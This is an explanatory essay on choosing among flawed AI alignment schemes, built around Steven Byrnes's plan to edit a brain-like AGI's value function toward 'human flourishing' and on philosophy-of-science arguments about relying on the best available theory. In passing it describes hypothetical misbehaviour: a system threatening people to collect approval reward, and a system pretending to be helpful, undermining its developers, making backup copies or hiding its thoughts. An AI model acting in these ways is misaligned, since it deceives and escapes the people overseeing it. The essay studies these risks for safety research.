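# Choosing Between Imperfect AI Alignment Schemes

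## The question, and a plan its own author called mediocre

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of it concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match or outdo people at most intellectual tasks, because a system that capable could do irreversible damage if it pursued the wrong goal. An *alignment scheme* is a plan for building or training an AI system so that it does what its developers intend and causes no catastrophe. Researchers have proposed many schemes, and every known one has *flaws*, meaning known or suspected ways it could fail to make the system safe. Anyone who wants to work on a scheme or use one therefore has to choose among imperfect candidates, and it is not obvious how much a flaw should count against a scheme when nobody has a better one.

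In March 2023 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher funded by the Astera Institute, published *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. He wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect the plan to succeed or to fail, and called it "the least-bad plan that I currently know". By success he meant a future much better than the present world, and he had no plan for reaching the best possible one. He was gloomy about the arrival of AGI overall, but more optimistic than some others about getting its goals near the intended target. As Byrnes read him, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the chance that developers would not get anywhere near that target at roughly 90% or higher.

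### How the plan works

Byrnes had a particular *threat model* in mind, meaning an account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. In his, which he set out again in December 2025 in *My AGI safety research*, someone eventually works out or reinvents the learning algorithm that the human brain runs during a lifetime. Developers can easily make money from the resulting "brain-like AGI" while it is weak enough to control. After that, everything depends on the system's motivations, which Byrnes expects to be very bad unless somebody invents a way to make them good. He also guesses that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will stall before they reach AGI, but grants that reasonable people disagree. The plan has little bearing on AI of a very different design, though he thought it could become relevant to language models if developers rebuilt them around reinforcement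 learning.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by means of a numerical reward. In the model-based variety, the system also learns a model of the world and uses it to judge plans before acting on them. Two components matter for Byrnes's plan. The world-model holds the system's concepts. The value function gives each thought, including each possible plan, a positive or negative score, which Byrnes calls its valence, and the system acts on plans that score well. As a simplification, he treats the valence of a complex thought as a weighted average of the valences of the concepts in it. In symbols, a thought T that combines concepts c₁ to cₙ has the value

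V(T) = w₁v(c₁) + w₂v(c₂) + … + wₙv(cₙ),

where v is the valence of a concept and the weights w depend on which aspects of the thought receive attention.

It follows that a change to one concept spreads to every plan that involves it. Byrnes's illustration is a person whose greatest idol declares that the moon is wonderful. The concept "moon" acquires a high valence, and soon moon-themed trading cards look attractive, a call for astronauts looks exciting, and a villain's plot to blow up the moon looks appalling. Nobody had to teach the person a separate attitude to each. The plan would do the same to a machine with the concept "human flourishing":

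1. Developers train the system as though capability were the only aim, with plenty of human language in the training data, until it has learned the concept. It needs the concept anyway to understand people who use the phrase.
2. They look for the concept inside the network by recording which artificial neurons become active when the phrase comes up, for example when a character in a YouTube video utters it.
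3. They check the candidate with interpretability methods, which are tools for working out what the internal parts of a network represent. They study when else these neurons fire and what they connect to.
4. They edit the value function so that the concept has an extremely high valence, and perhaps set every other valence to zero.
5. They let the system run, and it now favours plans that strongly activate the concept.

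The last two steps need some care because a system with zero valence on everything else might neglect to recharge its batteries. An all-knowing planner could work out that charging them serves human flourishing, but a real one needs shortcuts. Byrnes therefore suggests letting the old valences fade gradually while the learning algorithm gives new positive valence to whatever proves useful for the main goal.

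Reinforcement learning already shapes the value function, so a plan to edit it by hand needs a reason. Byrnes gave the clearest one in August 2025, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Ordinary training keeps adjusting a system's desires until they match the reward, including any mistakes in it. If human approval counts as reward, for example, a capable system can collect more of it by threatening the humans, which researchers call specification gaming. If developers insert a desire directly and then shield it from most further adjustment, training won't reshape it to match a flawed reward.

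Byrnes offered "human flourishing" only as an example of a target and left open what the best one would be. He explained why he did not choose "I am being corrigible and helpful", where corrigible means open to correction by humans. To find the neurons for that concept, developers would have to identify when the system is being sincerely helpful, but they cannot tell from its outward behaviour whether it is sincere or pretending. "Human flourishing" avoids this problem because the system can learn the concept by watching people.

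### The failures Byrnes conceded

Most of the objections to the plan appear in the post itself as questions, and Byrnes often answers that he doesn't know. He rejects outright the objection that a system that valued human flourishing might trick itself into believing that people were flourishing. He argues that deceiving itself would be a plan, which the value function would score by its existing standards, and by those standards self-deception helps nobody.

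He concedes that the developers might pick out the wrong concept. Neurons that fire when a video character says "human flourishing" may stand for a person saying those words, or for a person saying them on YouTube. His remedy is the interpretability check in step 3. The system must also treat the real world as real and videos as not real. This might require some training in a robot body, an expense that a rival developer could avoid. That expense is an example of a *safety tax*, the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe one.

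Byrnes also concedes a possible failure of *outer alignment*, which means that the training objective rewards what the developers want, and one of *inner alignment*, which means that the trained system pursues that objective and not some other goal. The terms fit his plan a little loosely, since his developers write the goal in by hand instead of rewarding it, but both kinds of failure are still possible. The outer failure is that "human flourishing" may be the wrong goal to write in. A system devoted to it might prevent people from turning themselves into something more than human, because transhuman flourishing is a poor match for the concept. The inner failure could come from the subgoals that acquire valence in step 5. There is no fundamental distinction between means and ends in the source code, so a system that reflects on what matters might come to favour its subgoals at people's expense.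 Byrnes replies that a subgoal inherits less valence than the goal it serves, so flourishing has a decent chance of remaining the strongest goal, and that he only needs its pull not to disappear altogether.

Timing is another weak point. The edit has to come after the system grasps the concept and before it is willing and able to undermine its developers, make backup copies or disguise its thoughts. Byrnes hoped training would leave a gap between those two moments. Isolating the system from the outside world might help, and so might starting with a stage of training in which it only observes and predicts. He thought the problem looked solvable.

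Byrnes had much less to say about what happens to the concept afterwards. "Human flourishing" is a bundle of associations, and as the system learns and the world changes, a new possibility can fit half of them and clash with the rest. The system will then somehow settle on what it cares about, and the developers will have no control over the result. The plan for this was to hope for the best. He also expected failures he could not name, since no human or animal has ever had motivations like these.

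### What became of the plan

*Pursuit* means spending research effort on a scheme without yet trusting it, and by that measure Byrnes hardly pursued his own plan. He wrote in the 2023 post that most of his research time was already going into human social instincts, the innate drives behind compassion and the wish for approval. He thought this work might clarify the mediocre plan or lead to a better one. He wanted to put something like those instincts into an AGI's reward function, which shapes desires as they form, instead of editing the desires afterwards. Byrnes argues that because people have such instincts and at least a few turn out wise and kind, there is some proof that the approach can work in principle. He published a sketch of the underlying neuroscience in 2024 and spent 2025 trying to apply it to alignment, which he found much harder.

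When he returned to the 2023 plan in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he was more pessimistic about it because the concept of "human flourishing" could break down in unfamiliar situations, and he now thought this problem was worse than it looked. "Human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good", so a person deciding whether a strange new situation counts as flourishing consults their own moral reactions and answers yes if it seems good. The concept seems to extend smoothly to new cases because the person's whole moral sense is guiding those judgments. A machine with the concept but without the human reactions has nothing comparable to consult. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that start with no positive or negative value attached, and end up indifferent to people.

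Byrnes anticipates the objection that language models give sensible answers when asked whether an odd science-fiction scenario is an example of human flourishing. He answers that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these scenarios are not really new to the models. That is a fair point about what the evidence can show, but it also leaves no easy way to test his own prediction, since brain-like AGI does not exist yet. His confidence in the plan fell because of an argument about concepts, without any experiment.

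By December 2025, Byrnes described the desire-editing plan and the social-instincts plan as something like two points on one spectrum. He said both had severe problems that might have no solution, but he had no better ideas. His main worry about social instincts was that they may produce decent behaviour only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society where nobody holds overwhelming power. He still kept to the social-instincts plan. In mid-2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he set aside the 2023 desire-editing plan, saying he was "currently much more pessimistic" about it.

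### Three questions in one

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, judged the same plan more kindly and included it in *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* in November 2023. He argued that its safety tax was low because it suits a kind of AI that developers were likely to build anyway and requires little extra design work or computation. Companies might therefore adopt it voluntarily. By "promising" he meant that he had found no compelling argument that the plan would fail, and he thought possible points of failure were not enough reason to dismiss it.

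Herd and Byrnes disagreed about rather little in 2023. Herd did not know whether the plan would hold up in a system that keeps learning and modifying itself, which is close to the problem that later troubled Byrnes most. Even if the plan was as good as it looked, Herd put the chance of disaster at around half. Much of the difference between "promising" and "mediocre" arises because they are answers to different questions. Asking whether a scheme is worth pursuing can mean at least three things.

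The question can mean "Is this the best scheme anyone knows?" A scheme can meet that standard by being less bad than the others. In 2023, Byrnes considered his plan the best known for the one kind of AI he had in mind. In 2026, he considered a different plan the best known, though he said he hated it and expected it to fail.

It can also mean asking whether the scheme deserves research, which depends on what the work might teach and what else the researcher could be doing. Byrnes ranked his plan first but still spent most of his time on something else. Herd wanted more people to study the plan, partly because he thought developers might well try a plan this obvious even if no one had examined it.

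Or it can mean, "May anyone rely on the scheme?" *Reliance* is training, using or releasing a powerful system because of trust in a scheme. Byrnes said only that his plan is more or less what he would propose if someone published the algorithm for a dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow and people urgently had to do something. He does not recommend in his post that anyone build such a system without that emergency and trust the plan to keep it safe. Herd saw that readers could easily overlook this condition. He hesitated to publish at all, because a promising but untested plan gives developers an excuse to proceed at full speed.

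## The argument from having nothing better

When critics point out the flaws in a plan like Byrnes's, a defender can reply that nobody has offered a better one. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. This scheme has flaws.
2. No known scheme has fewer flaws, or milder ones.
3. Developers have to choose some scheme.
4. Therefore the flaws are no reason to drop this scheme.

The argument is partly sound, because a flaw that all the candidates share is no reason to prefer one to another. If every known scheme depended on the same unproven tool, that would not favour any of them over the rest. It would still favour a course of action that avoided the tool altogether, so the argument depends heavily on whether developers have to choose a scheme. "Drop" is also ambiguous, since it could mean no longer pursuing the scheme or only refusing to rely on it.

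### Why scientists keep theories that have failed tests

The argument has respectable precedents in the philosophy of science. Karl Popper taught that scientists should propose bold theories and give them up when experiments contradict them. Imre Lakatos, who admired Popper, thought the simple version of this rule could not be right, and gave two reasons in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968).

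An experiment never tests a theory alone. Lakatos used the example of William Prout's hypothesis that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. The chemist Jean Stas measured chlorine at 35.5. This refutes the hypothesis only if the sample was pure, and chemists relied on their purification procedures to judge that. They could just as well have kept the hypothesis and blamed the procedures. Prout's idea eventually prevailed, because natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes that those procedures could not separate.

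The other reason is that every theory conflicts with some observations from the start. In Lakatos's phrase, all theories are "born refuted". If one well-supported conflict were enough to eliminate a theory, scientists would have to reject every theory. Lakatos concluded that scientists should eliminate a theory only when they accept a better one.

Lakatos developed the rule in an essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Musgrave: "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory." By his definition, a better theory must predict facts that the old one made improbable or ruled out, account for everything the old one got right, and pass tests of some of its new predictions. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, but on his account they had no grounds for rejecting Newton until Einstein's theory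 met these conditions.

Thomas Kuhn had made a related claim about how scientists behave. A paradigm is a theory together with the methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. Kuhn (1962) argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that deciding to reject one paradigm always means deciding to accept another at the same time. He thought that a scientist who abandons a paradigm without replacing it has stopped doing science. For sixty years, for example, Newtonian calculations gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to Earth. A few people suggested changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics, and the theory survived.

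Lakatos and Kuhn explain why scientists keep working with a theory that has known problems when it has no rival. Lakatos did not ask anyone to believe such a theory, since he assumed that everyone knew it was in trouble. By analogy, the lack of a better alignment scheme is a reason to keep working on a flawed one, but not a reason to rely on it.

Lakatos also attached conditions that a defender of a flawed scheme might find uncomfortable. In the 1970 essay he stressed the urgency of replacing any hypothesis with a better one, whether or not experiments have contradicted it, and he wanted scientists to propose rival theories early. He criticized people who rescue a theory from each new objection by adding an assumption that predicts nothing new, and he called the resulting series of theories "degenerating". On his view, the lack of an alternative is mostly a reason to look for one.

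Scientists also had some reason to keep the theories in these examples. Kuhn limited his claim to theories that had already become paradigms, and Lakatos required a successor to explain the old theory's successes. Newton's theory had made many correct predictions, which scientists would have lost by abandoning it too soon. No scheme for aligning AGI has a similar record, because nobody has built AGI.

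Finally, scientists can usually wait. Kuhn described three ways a scientific crisis can end: the old paradigm copes after all, a new one replaces it, or scientists decide that they cannot solve the problem yet and leave it for a later generation with better tools. The motion of the moon's perigee, for example, went unexplained without harming anyone. The argument from having nothing better rules out waiting, and neither Kuhn nor Lakatos gives a reason to rule it out.

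### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, raised the best-known objection to trusting the winner of a comparison. He was criticizing inference to the best explanation, which means concluding that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality* (Shaffer, 2021) quotes the central passage from his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. Van Fraassen argues that scientists can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so "our selection may be the best of a bad lot". Believing a hypothesis means thinking it more likely true than false, and comparing it with its known rivals cannot establish that it is.

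Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, restated the objection as two premises. The "ranking premise" is that testing can show which of the available theories is most likely to be true, but not how likely it is to be true. The "no-privilege premise" is that scientists have no reason to think that the true theory is among those they have come up with. Together, the premises imply that scientists can know which available theory is best and still have no reason to believe it. Lipton compared believing that theory to believing that Jones will win at the Olympics when all one knows is that he is the fastest miler in Britain.

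A bad lot is a set of known candidates in which even the best is not good. Dellsén gives an example in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*. Someone hears scratching and little feet in the wall, and their cheese disappears. The explanations they consider are an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is still very unlikely, and they have not thought of a much likelier explanation, a mouse.

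The bad-lot objection shows only that the best theory might be missing from the list scientists consider, and scientists might reply that this does not happen often. Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, which he set out in 2006, gives a reason to expect that it does. Stanford argued from the historical record that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors came to accept, and that today's scientists are probably in the same position.

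#### Lipton's replies

Lipton rejected the objection and gave two replies. One was that scientists can compare a theory with its own negation. Because one of the two must be true, anyone who can rank them reliably learns whether the theory is probably true, even if there are rival theories no one has thought of. Dellsén answers that this comparison does not work for explanations. If a broken lock and overturned furniture suggest a burglary, the negation, that no such burglary took place, explains neither the lock nor the furniture. If explanatory power decides the matter, the burglary wins automatically, and so would any far-fetched story compared with its negation. For an alignment scheme, the corresponding question is whether it is more likely to work than to fail, which is the right question, but ranking the scheme against other schemes does not answer it.

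Lipton's other, more ingenious reply is that the two premises of the objection contradict each other. Scientists rank new theories using background theories they already accept, and if those were badly wrong, they would distort the ranking. But scientists chose those background theories through earlier rankings. So scientists who rank reliably must have been coming up with roughly true theories all along.

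Dellsén thinks Lipton's argument depends on an ambiguity in "reliably". The word might mean that scientists rank theories according to the evidence they have. They can do that even if their background theories are completely wrong, because evidence can mislead. Until the 1950s or so, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents over Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, so geologists who followed it ranked the worse theory higher. Or "reliably" might mean that scientists rank theories by how close they are to the truth. Lipton's conclusion then follows, but no one who took the objection seriously would have granted that scientists can do this.

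Dellsén seems to have the stronger argument. Even if Lipton were right, his reply would be strongest for sciences with a large body of well-tested background theory. Lipton also allowed that in particular cases scientists fail to come up with anything even approximately correct. AGI alignment could easily be one of those cases.

#### Two more recent defences

Shaffer defends inference to the best explanation by separating two standards of rationality, one for ideal reasoners and one for real ones. An ideal reasoner knows every possible hypothesis, including the true one, while a real reasoner knows only some. Shaffer argues that real reasoners are perfectly rational to accept the best hypothesis they know provisionally. According to Shaffer, van Fraassen reaches his conclusion only by judging real reasoners by the ideal standard.

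This doesn't address van Fraassen's worry. Suppose that three known hypotheses have probabilities of 10%, 5% and 5%, and that the remaining 80% belongs to hypotheses nobody has thought of. The first is the most likely of the three, and a person could reasonably start work on it. But if they had a rough idea of these probabilities, it would be odd by any standard of rationality for them to believe it.

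Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, takes the problem more seriously and distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. In the easy cases, someone has carelessly overlooked an alternative. For example, a man finds a mess in the kitchen and angrily blames the flatmate he has quarrelled with, without considering that the other flatmate could have made it. Davey deals with such cases by requiring that the hypothesis be the best of all those *easily available*, including any the man would have thought of if he had calmed down or asked somebody.

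In a hard case, the investigators have been careful but still do not understand their subject well enough to trust the explanation that seems best. Davey imagines people searching for Bigfoot in a strange forest whose wildlife even experts know little about. After many failed searches, the best explanation seems to be that there is no Bigfoot. Davey agrees that it would be premature to believe this while they keep finding surprises in the forest, but argues that it is equally premature to believe that this is the *best* explanation. They might learn next month that some animals in the forest are extraordinarily good at hiding, which would change how the explanations rank. To be justified in calling an explanation the best, they would need grounds for expecting it to stay the best as evidence comes in, and until then it is a conjecture.

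"Best available" may not normally mean so much. A sports fan can know who the fastest miler in Britain is without knowing who it will be next year. But if Davey is right, he has saved the inference by making its premise much harder to establish. That makes it harder to move from "no known scheme has fewer flaws" to confidence in a scheme. By Davey's standard, calling a scheme the best available is usually a conjecture, because rankings of alignment schemes change. By 2026, for example, Byrnes no longer ranked his own 2023 plan first.

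### Choosing what to do

So far the objection concerns belief, but a developer choosing a scheme has to act. A person trapped in a burning building may know of three ways out, the best of which offers a one-in-five chance of survival. They should take it even though they should not believe that it will save them.

Unknown alternatives also matter differently for theories and for schemes. A theory that nobody has thought of may still be true, in which case the best known theory is false. But no one can use a scheme today that nobody has thought of, however good it may be. The person in the burning building is therefore not choosing badly just because a cleverer architect could have found a fourth way out. When the choice is between actions, the list needs to contain everything that the people choosing are able to do, but not every scheme that could exist.

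A list of known schemes usually fails this test. Lipton gave the example of a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug with serious side effects. The doctor needs to know how likely the drug is to work, not just that it is likelier to work than any other drug. To use invented figures, suppose that 30% of patients who take drug A survive and 20% of those who take drug B survive. If the disease kills everyone who goes untreated, the doctor should prescribe A. If 95% of untreated patients recover, the doctor should prescribe neither. Drug A is better than drug B in both cases, but whether to prescribe it depends on how patients do without treatment.

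The survival rate without treatment is the *baseline*. For an alignment scheme, the baseline is what would happen if nobody used it. Claiming that developers have to choose some scheme removes the baseline from the comparison. This is sometimes legitimate, since there may be very few options in the kind of emergency for which Byrnes offered his 2023 plan. At other times developers could also search for new schemes or decline to build the system, and an argument that compares only the known schemes omits these options.

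The argument can therefore justify choosing the best of several poor schemes, but only if its defender can show that no options have been left out. Even then, the lack of a better option does not make the scheme more likely to work.

### When a failed search counts as evidence

The lack of alternatives may also be evidence that the existing candidate is good, if capable people have looked hard for something better and found nothing. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, worked out when this reasoning is valid for scientific theories. They had in mind fields like string theory, whose characteristic predictions current experiments cannot come close to testing. Some physicists trust such theories anyway, partly because they have been unable to find another that meets the same requirements.

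The conclusion is about whether a theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning consistent with all past and future observations, not whether it is true. The failed search bears on the theory through the unknown number of rivals, which are other theories that meet the same theoretical requirements and fit the existing data but make different predictions about some future experiments. If there are few rivals, a failed search is less surprising, and scientists are less likely to have settled on a wrong theory. A failed search therefore makes it more likely that there are few rivals, which makes the theory more likely to be empirically adequate.

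Dawid and colleagues prove that a failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate if five conditions hold:

1. For anyone who already knew the number of rivals, learning that the search had failed would say nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem, which includes the limits of the scientists' skill and equipment, is independent of the number of rivals.
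3. A failed search does not become more likely as the number of rivals grows, or less likely as the problem becomes harder.
4. The theory does not become more likely to be adequate as the number of rivals grows.
5. For at least two possible numbers of rivals, the smaller number makes a failed search strictly more likely at some level of difficulty, and also makes the theory strictly more likely to be adequate.

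The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain of it and conditions 3 and 4 extend to that case.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that there are few rivals with probability 0.3 and many with probability 0.7. The theory is adequate with probability 0.5 if there are few and 0.1 if there are many. A search for rivals fails with probability 0.9 if there are few and 0.2 if there are many. Before the search,

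P(adequate) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

The search then fails. The probability of that was

P(failed search) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41,

so the probability that there are few rivals rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The theory's new probability is

P(adequate | failed search) ≈ 0.66 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.1 ≈ 0.36.

The theory has gone from 0.22 to about 0.36 without a single new experiment. It is still more likely to be wrong than right.

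#### The problem may simply be too hard

Dawid and colleagues point out a serious limitation of this argument. Scientists may fail to find rivals to a theory because few exist, or because the problem is too difficult for them. A failed search can support both explanations, and it may be stronger evidence that the problem is too difficult than that the theory is true.

To extend the example, suppose there is an even chance that the problem is so hard that searches nearly always fail, with probability 0.95 if there are few rivals and 0.9 if there are many. If the problem is not that hard, the earlier figures apply. A failed search now raises the theory's probability only from 0.22 to about 0.27, and raises the probability that the problem is very hard from 0.5 to about 0.69. If scientists were sure from the start that the problem was that hard, a failed search would leave the theory's probability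 at about 0.22.

Other philosophers have debated the argument's assumptions. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version that does not need the number of rivals to be independent of the problem's complexity. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objected that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied to a different worry, that the argument has a noticeable effect only if someone picks convenient starting probabilities. He argued that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. That condition is hard for alignment research to meet, because the field has not yet had the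 chance to succeed or fail at its main task.

### Why a failed search says less about schemes

Even a successful field would have to change the result to apply it to alignment schemes. Dawid and colleagues discuss only theories, and the extension that follows is this report's inference from their conditions.

The trouble is with condition 4, together with the requirement in condition 5 that fewer rivals make the theory more likely to be adequate. This is reasonable for theories because rival theories exclude each other. If ten theories fit the existing data and make conflicting predictions, at most one can be right about everything. Scientists who pick one without further guidance have at best a one-in-ten chance of picking correctly, and the chance improves as the number of rivals falls.

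Schemes do not exclude each other in this way. Byrnes's desire-editing and social-instincts plans could both work, or both fail. Of ten schemes that look plausible, all ten might work, or three, or none. Someone who has picked one needs to know the *proportion* that would work, which can't be inferred from the number of schemes. Learning that there are no other plausible schemes therefore need not give them any reason to think better of their own.

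If the chance that a scheme works is 0.22 whether it has few or many alternatives, a failed search leaves it at 0.22. It could even go down. A large number of workable schemes would suggest that alignment is a fairly easy problem, and in that case any particular scheme would be more likely to work. Suppose that the probabilities are the same as in the original example except that the scheme works with probability 0.1 if there are few workable alternatives and 0.5 if there are many. Its initial chance of working is

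0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38.

After a failed search, few alternatives have a probability of about 0.66, and the scheme's chance of working falls to

0.66 × 0.1 + 0.34 × 0.5 ≈ 0.24.

The same failed search that supported the theory counted against the scheme. Nobody knows which set of figures is more accurate for alignment, and the answer may differ between schemes. A search can also produce more ordinary evidence. If researchers put all the candidates through the same demanding tests and only one passed, its test results would give them some reason to think well of it.

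A failed search reliably changes how much people give up by choosing the scheme they have. Suppose that a scheme has a 0.22 chance of working, and that another year's search has a 0.6 chance of finding one that works with probability 0.5. If waiting does no harm and people can fall back on the old scheme, waiting gives them an overall chance of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.22, or about 0.39. By committing to the old scheme now, they would give up 0.17. If a long, failed search then convinces them that another year has only a 0.1 chance of finding the better scheme, waiting gives them an overall chance of about 0.25, and they would give up only 0.03 by committing. The case for settling on the old scheme is now much stronger, although the scheme's chance of working is still 0.22.

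## When a flawed scheme deserves research

An alignment scheme with a 22% chance of working may be worth studying even though it is far too unreliable to depend on, because a year of research can produce useful results even if the scheme fails.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a scientific theory and pursuing it. Scientists who accept a theory treat it as if it were true and need evidence to justify that, while those who pursue it only work on it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, take up Peter Achinstein's description of this work: stating the idea precisely, relating it to other ideas, applying it in new areas, and deriving consequences and testing them. A scientist can do all of this without thinking the idea is even probable.

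Lichtenstein (2021) explains in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* that Laudan considered a research tradition acceptable if it is good at solving problems now, and worth pursuing if it is quickly getting better at solving them. A young theory with a poor record could therefore be worth pursuing long before anyone should accept it, while a mature theory with nothing left to discover could be acceptable but not worth pursuing.

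Lichtenstein argues that people often mistake one kind of disagreement for another. In cases from astronomy, geology and biology, scientists seemed to be arguing about which theory was currently better, but he thinks many of them disagreed about which theory would be better in future, or which questions mattered most. Alignment researchers can misunderstand each other in the same way. Two of them may agree about every flaw in a scheme but disagree about whether to study it, because they are worried about different threat models.

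The standard for pursuing an idea is looser in some ways than the standard for accepting it. Duerr and Fischer point out that scientists choosing what to work on can reasonably use analogies and rules of thumb that would be far too weak to justify belief, since the evidence often doesn't exist yet. Scientists can also pursue two incompatible theories at once. But Duerr and Fischer deny that the standard for pursuit is just a weaker version of the standard for acceptance, because an idea worth pursuing also has to promise something.

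### What makes the work worthwhile

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, suggested choosing which hypotheses to test on economic grounds, because there are far more than anyone can test and each test takes time, energy and money. Duerr and Fischer develop this into a general framework in which scientists weigh the knowledge they expect to gain against the resources they expect to use. An idea can be worth pursuing in itself and still be a worse choice than another project that is expected to yield more knowledge for the same resources.

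Some research is useful whatever the result. From the 1980s until 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from looking for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, whether they found the particle or ruled it out. Arguments of this type are called "no-lose theorems".

Duerr and Fischer call their own version of the framework the "virtue-economic account". They measure an idea's prospects by the theoretical virtues it might turn out to have, such as explanatory power, coherence and agreement with observation. Experts have to weigh these virtues by judgment rather than calculate a total. Their weights must also fit the judgments they make about other cases, so they cannot invent new weights to favour a pet project.

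Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, put the economic idea into a formula. Pursuing an idea can end with scientists accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Each outcome has some value V, and the value of pursuit is

P(accept) × V(accept) + P(reject) × V(reject) + P(undecided) × V(undecided) − expected practical cost.

The second term matters most for flawed schemes, because rejecting an idea can be valuable too. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues say it can even be rational to work on an idea already known to be false, if the work improves a technique or eliminates a possibility with little effort. The effort required can also depend on whether the idea is true, since some ideas are easy to confirm if true but hard to refute if false.

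They also warn that deep learning can create "illusions of pursuitworthiness" by making some research so quick and easy that scientists overestimate how much an idea deserves to be pursued. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake with schemes that are easy to try on current models.

Another recent proposal, the apokritic model, starts from criticism instead of costs and benefits. It treats a pursuit as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions, and people can criticize the pursuit when it breaks those norms. This gives a reason to prefer a scheme with plainly stated flaws to one so vague that nobody can find any. That preference also fits the economic view, because researchers learn little when a plan without specific claims fails.

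For alignment, the common core of these accounts can be written as

W = pG + (1 − p)L − C − H,

where p is the chance that the research succeeds, G is the gain if it does, L is the value of what people learn if it fails, C is the cost of the work, and H is the expected harm it does. The philosophers do not supply the last term. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues leave ethical considerations out for simplicity, which does little damage when their running example is predicting the shapes of proteins. Alignment research could make the catastrophe it is trying to prevent more likely, so H has to be included.

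### Two ways to spend a year

Suppose that a team has a year to spend on one of two projects. Scheme A is the best scheme anyone knows, and a year's work has a 10% chance of turning it into something that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The other project is a search for new schemes, with a 3% chance of finding one that cuts the risk by 20 points. The expected gains are

Scheme A: 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points

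Search: 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points.

The team should search for a new scheme instead of working on scheme A, even though the search will probably find nothing and A's defenders are right that no better scheme is known. The known schemes may all be bad, and the team can look for others.

The margin is small, however. If the search has only a 2% chance of success, it is worth 0.4 points and scheme A is the better choice. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance for research that has not started, so the example doesn't show that searching is usually better.

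The lessons of failure can also reverse the result. Say that a failed year on scheme A would reveal why schemes of its type break down, which is worth 0.2 points, while a failed search would teach only 0.05 points' worth. Then

Scheme A: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68 points

Search: 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 0.65 points.

Scheme A is now slightly ahead because of what researchers would learn from it in the nine cases out of ten where it fails. The cost C doesn't affect the comparison, since both projects use the same team for the same year. The harm H could easily affect it.

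### The case for working on flawed ideas

Shimi (2022) wrote, "I wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal," in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, an essay published by the AI safety company Conjecture. He still thought the field was making progress and wanted people to put more work into many of these proposals. He reasoned that research seldom advances through one clearly correct insight. More often, people build on ideas that look unpromising, and later researchers correct them or keep only a useful fragment.

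Shimi's examples come from several sciences. Copernicus's sun-centred system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Computer science grew out of a dry dispute about the foundations of mathematics. Complexity theorists have learned more by studying why their problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions. Shimi took the phrase "productive mistakes" from the mathematician Goro Shimura's memories of his friend Yutaka Taniyama, who made many mistakes, mostly in the right direction. Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's last theorem by way of a conjecture the two had formulated.

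Shimi applied the idea to alignment researchers one by one. For example, he doubted that brain-like AGI would arrive first, but he credited Byrnes with finding a robust way to bring results from neuroscience into alignment. He disagreed with how the Alignment Research Center had framed the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, and with every solution proposed so far. But he saw that the problem had led people either to attempt a solution or to explain why none was possible. In terms of the formula, he was claiming that L is large even when p is tiny.

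One objection is that the field may not have time for this. Shimi expected it to have 5 to 15 years and admitted that fundamental science has usually been slower. He answered that researchers should find ways to speed science up and that they need people with different approaches, because each approach soon runs out of new evidence.

The historical examples are weaker support than they seem, because people remember Copernicus, whose idea eventually succeeded, and have forgotten most of the unpromising ideas that never did. Shimi himself says that most new attempts will be garbage. His examples show that flaws alone are not enough to condemn an idea, but they do little to help a researcher pick the productive mistakes in advance.

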